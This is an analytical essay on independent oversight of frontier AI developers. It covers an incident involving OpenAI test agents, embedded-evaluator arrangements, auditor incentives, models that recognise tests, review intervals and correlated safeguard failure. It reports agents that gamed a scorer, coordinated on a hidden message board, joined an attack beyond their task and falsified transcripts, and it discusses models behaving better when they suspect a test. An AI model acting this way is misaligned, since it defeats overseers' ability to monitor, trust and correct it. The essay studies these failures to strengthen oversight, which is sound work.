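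The trouble began because the test mistakenly included some impossible tasks, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. One agent turned the store into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the "flags", pieces of data that prove a successful hack. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents organised large projects to get around the check they expected, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal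 the answers.

The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding them better. Since they were trying to fool the scorer, OpenAI also needs to remove impossible tasks from its tests and find out why so many agents joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. A reviewer who could only question the finished model would have had little chance of learning any of this.

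In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the researchers needed something like AL3's transcripts, but not its access to the model's internal calculations. They also needed more than the two days OpenAI had planned for their visit. OpenAI invited them back twice so that it could answer their questions about the data and give them a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name, and they might have published that mistake if they had stopped after two days.

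Even so, the investigation had serious gaps. The researchers couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI's response to the attack and the earlier history were also out of scope, although Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

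The logs were not fully reliable either. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such false entries, though all those it saw were small in scale. A company should therefore keep a second record that its agents can't alter, and reviewers should compare it with the transcripts.

### Embedded evaluators

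In September, two months after the attack, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These evaluators would work inside the company, where they would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that month that OpenAI would do the same.

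In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this arrangement. It argues that a test of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator can't discover this by questioning the model.

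Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

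These terms apply only to METR so far. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. They divide the work as follows:

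- Apollo Research examines whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. A further METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains.
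- Goodfire analyses models' internal calculations during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and is allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from a report, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

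Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

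The restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging. Evaluators who don't know about a problem won't ask for the right document. An employee who has seen the problem can point it out, but can now approach the evaluators only if the company knows. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC article, reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the episode could discourage other employees from speaking up.

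Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports on a review that began before Amodei's pledge. METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

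Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would show other companies how to speed up too. That is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential.

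METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR was therefore independent enough to contradict Anthropic in public. Under a conditional permission, however, crossing a threshold can trigger new safeguards, so someone other than the company would need the authority to settle such a disagreement.

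### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs companies to let it in. METR admitted that while drafting its report, it was aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This influenced some of its wording and redactions,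 though it stands by its conclusions. Almost any reviewer would feel the same pressure if a company could refuse to invite it back.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

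An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much such ties can matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the rules for two years:

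1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the normal rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but engineers who took their own measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more honest under the new ones, so the change came from their incentives rather than from hiring better people.

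The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, probably because the regulator could punish the worst offenders and now had more accurate information about them. Better audits might have changed little if nobody had been able to act on the results.

The experiment gives strong reason to worry about rules like those in Illinois, where AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors. But it tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one helped. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model, because engineers who test the same chimney should get similar results and can compare them with a legal limit. Competent AI evaluators can disagree about what their evidence means, as METR and Anthropic did.

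Gujarat also had many plants and auditors, whereas only a few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so random assignment would often send a company a team it already knows. Central payment seems easier to copy, since a government could charge developers a fee and pay the evaluators itself. A second team could repeat a sample of the hacking tests, which have fairly clear results. The government would also have to guarantee the evaluators' access, or the company could still punish an unwelcome report by refusing to cooperate next time.

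### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest reviewer can get a false result if the model recognises the test. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

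Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this happens. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

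These measurements are from 2025, and newer models are probably better at recognising tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra may sometimes have recognised a test. The agents in the Hugging Face logs went further. They discussed how the scorer worked, guessed what it would check and tried to falsify the evidence. They guessed wrong about the transcript check, which shows that a model can adjust its behaviour to a test it misunderstands.

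A clean test result is weaker evidence when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, a reviewer who runs 100 of them has a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.98¹⁰⁰). If it instead recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of tests, and the chance of a clean result rises to 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰). The reviewer would then probably approve the model, even though it still misbehaves in 2% of real tasks. Running more tests would help only if the model failed to recognise some of them.

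A model's ability to recognise a test mainly affects results that make it look safe. Astra showed that it could break into AISI's simulated network, whether or not it recognised the test. Failing to break in would have been weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because a model can underperform on purpose. A licensor should therefore readily accept a result that shows a dangerous capability, but ask for more evidence before relying on one that shows none.

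Some of that evidence can come from ordinary use. If a company keeps records of what its models do on real tasks, reviewers can compare those records with test results. They can also build tests from real tasks, which makes the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. With AL3 access, they can look for internal signs that the model detects a test, though these methods are still experimental.

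### How long a failed safeguard goes unnoticed

A simple calculation shows why the interval between reviews matters. Suppose reviewers check a safeguard every T months, and each review has a probability p of finding a fault. If the safeguard fails at a random moment, the next review is on average T/2 months away. Reviewers need 1/p reviews on average to find the fault, so after the first review they need another 1/p − 1, each T months apart. The expected delay is:

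T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each review finds half of the faults (p = 0.5, chosen only for illustration), yearly reviews take 18 months on average to find a fault, while monthly reviews take 1.5 months.

AI models can improve greatly in that time. One widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that it was doubling roughly every four months. The last column of this table shows how much it would grow at that rate before reviewers find the fault.

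| Interval between reviews | Expected delay if p = 0.5 | Growth in a measure that doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 4.5 months | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| 12 months | 18 months | 23 times |

A developer may have replaced its model several times in 18 months, so the reviewers could find a fault in a filter that now protects a far more capable model than the one they approved. However, a model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous.

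Frequent reviews are valuable even if each one is fairly superficial. Even a perfect yearly review would find a fault six months after it appeared, on average. A monthly review would beat the yearly review in the table as long as it found more than about one fault in 18. However, a full evaluation under the EU's Code takes at least 20 business days, so a team that had to finish one every month couldn't do much else. It would be better to run quick automated checks often and a thorough review every few months.

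The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. But a team that repeats the same tests will probably miss the same fault again. If its methods can't detect half of all faults, it will never find that half, however many reviews it does. Changing the tests or the team between reviews would help.

The formula also assumes that safeguards fail at random moments. Many failures follow a visible event, such as a major update, a new tool for the model, a published jailbreak or a theft. Waiting for the next scheduled review after such an event wastes time. A permission should therefore require a new review within days of certain events, and suspend the affected use if the company doesn't allow the review.

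If OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards in May, a duty to report this to reviewers could have triggered a review about two months before the Hugging Face attack. But the main message board in the attack appeared on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Even a monthly review would probably not have fallen between those dates. The company needs automatic monitoring that can stop its agents at once, and outside reviewers should test whether that monitoring works.

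Event triggers also depend on a company noticing an event and reporting it, so regular reviews are still necessary to catch failures that go unnoticed or unreported. The triggers have to be selective too. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he calls 80 incidents involving a loss of control. If every minor incident required a full review, the few qualified evaluators would have little time for the serious ones. A quick first look within a day or two could identify which incidents need further review.

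### Safeguards that fail together

Even a rare shared weakness can make stacked safeguards much less effective. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose 1% of attempts use a trick that defeats all three, and the safeguards still fail independently against the rest. About 1.1% of attempts get through (1% + 99% × 0.1%), 11 times as many as before.

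Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because 1.01% of attempts would still get through. Blocking half of the attempts that exploit the weakness would reduce the total to about 0.6%. Reviewers should therefore spend more time looking for shared weaknesses than counting safeguards.

Tested alone, each safeguard in this example stops 89.1% of attempts instead of 90%. In a test of 1,000 attempts, about 109 would get through instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. If the reviewers make the same 1,000 attempts against all three safeguards together, about 11 will succeed instead of one, a difference that is much easier to see.

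The false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts could make several safeguards fail together. If an automatic monitor, a second AI model and a human analyst all read the same falsified transcript, it can fool all three. A safeguard that uses different evidence, such as a separate record of network traffic, would be more likely to catch the false entries.

These figures are again only illustrations, and the calculation is less reassuring with real attackers, who choose their methods deliberately and share what works. Once somebody publishes a trick that defeats all three safeguards, the proportion of attempts that use it can rise from 1% to nearly all within days. The safeguards would then stop almost no attempts, even though each had passed its last review.
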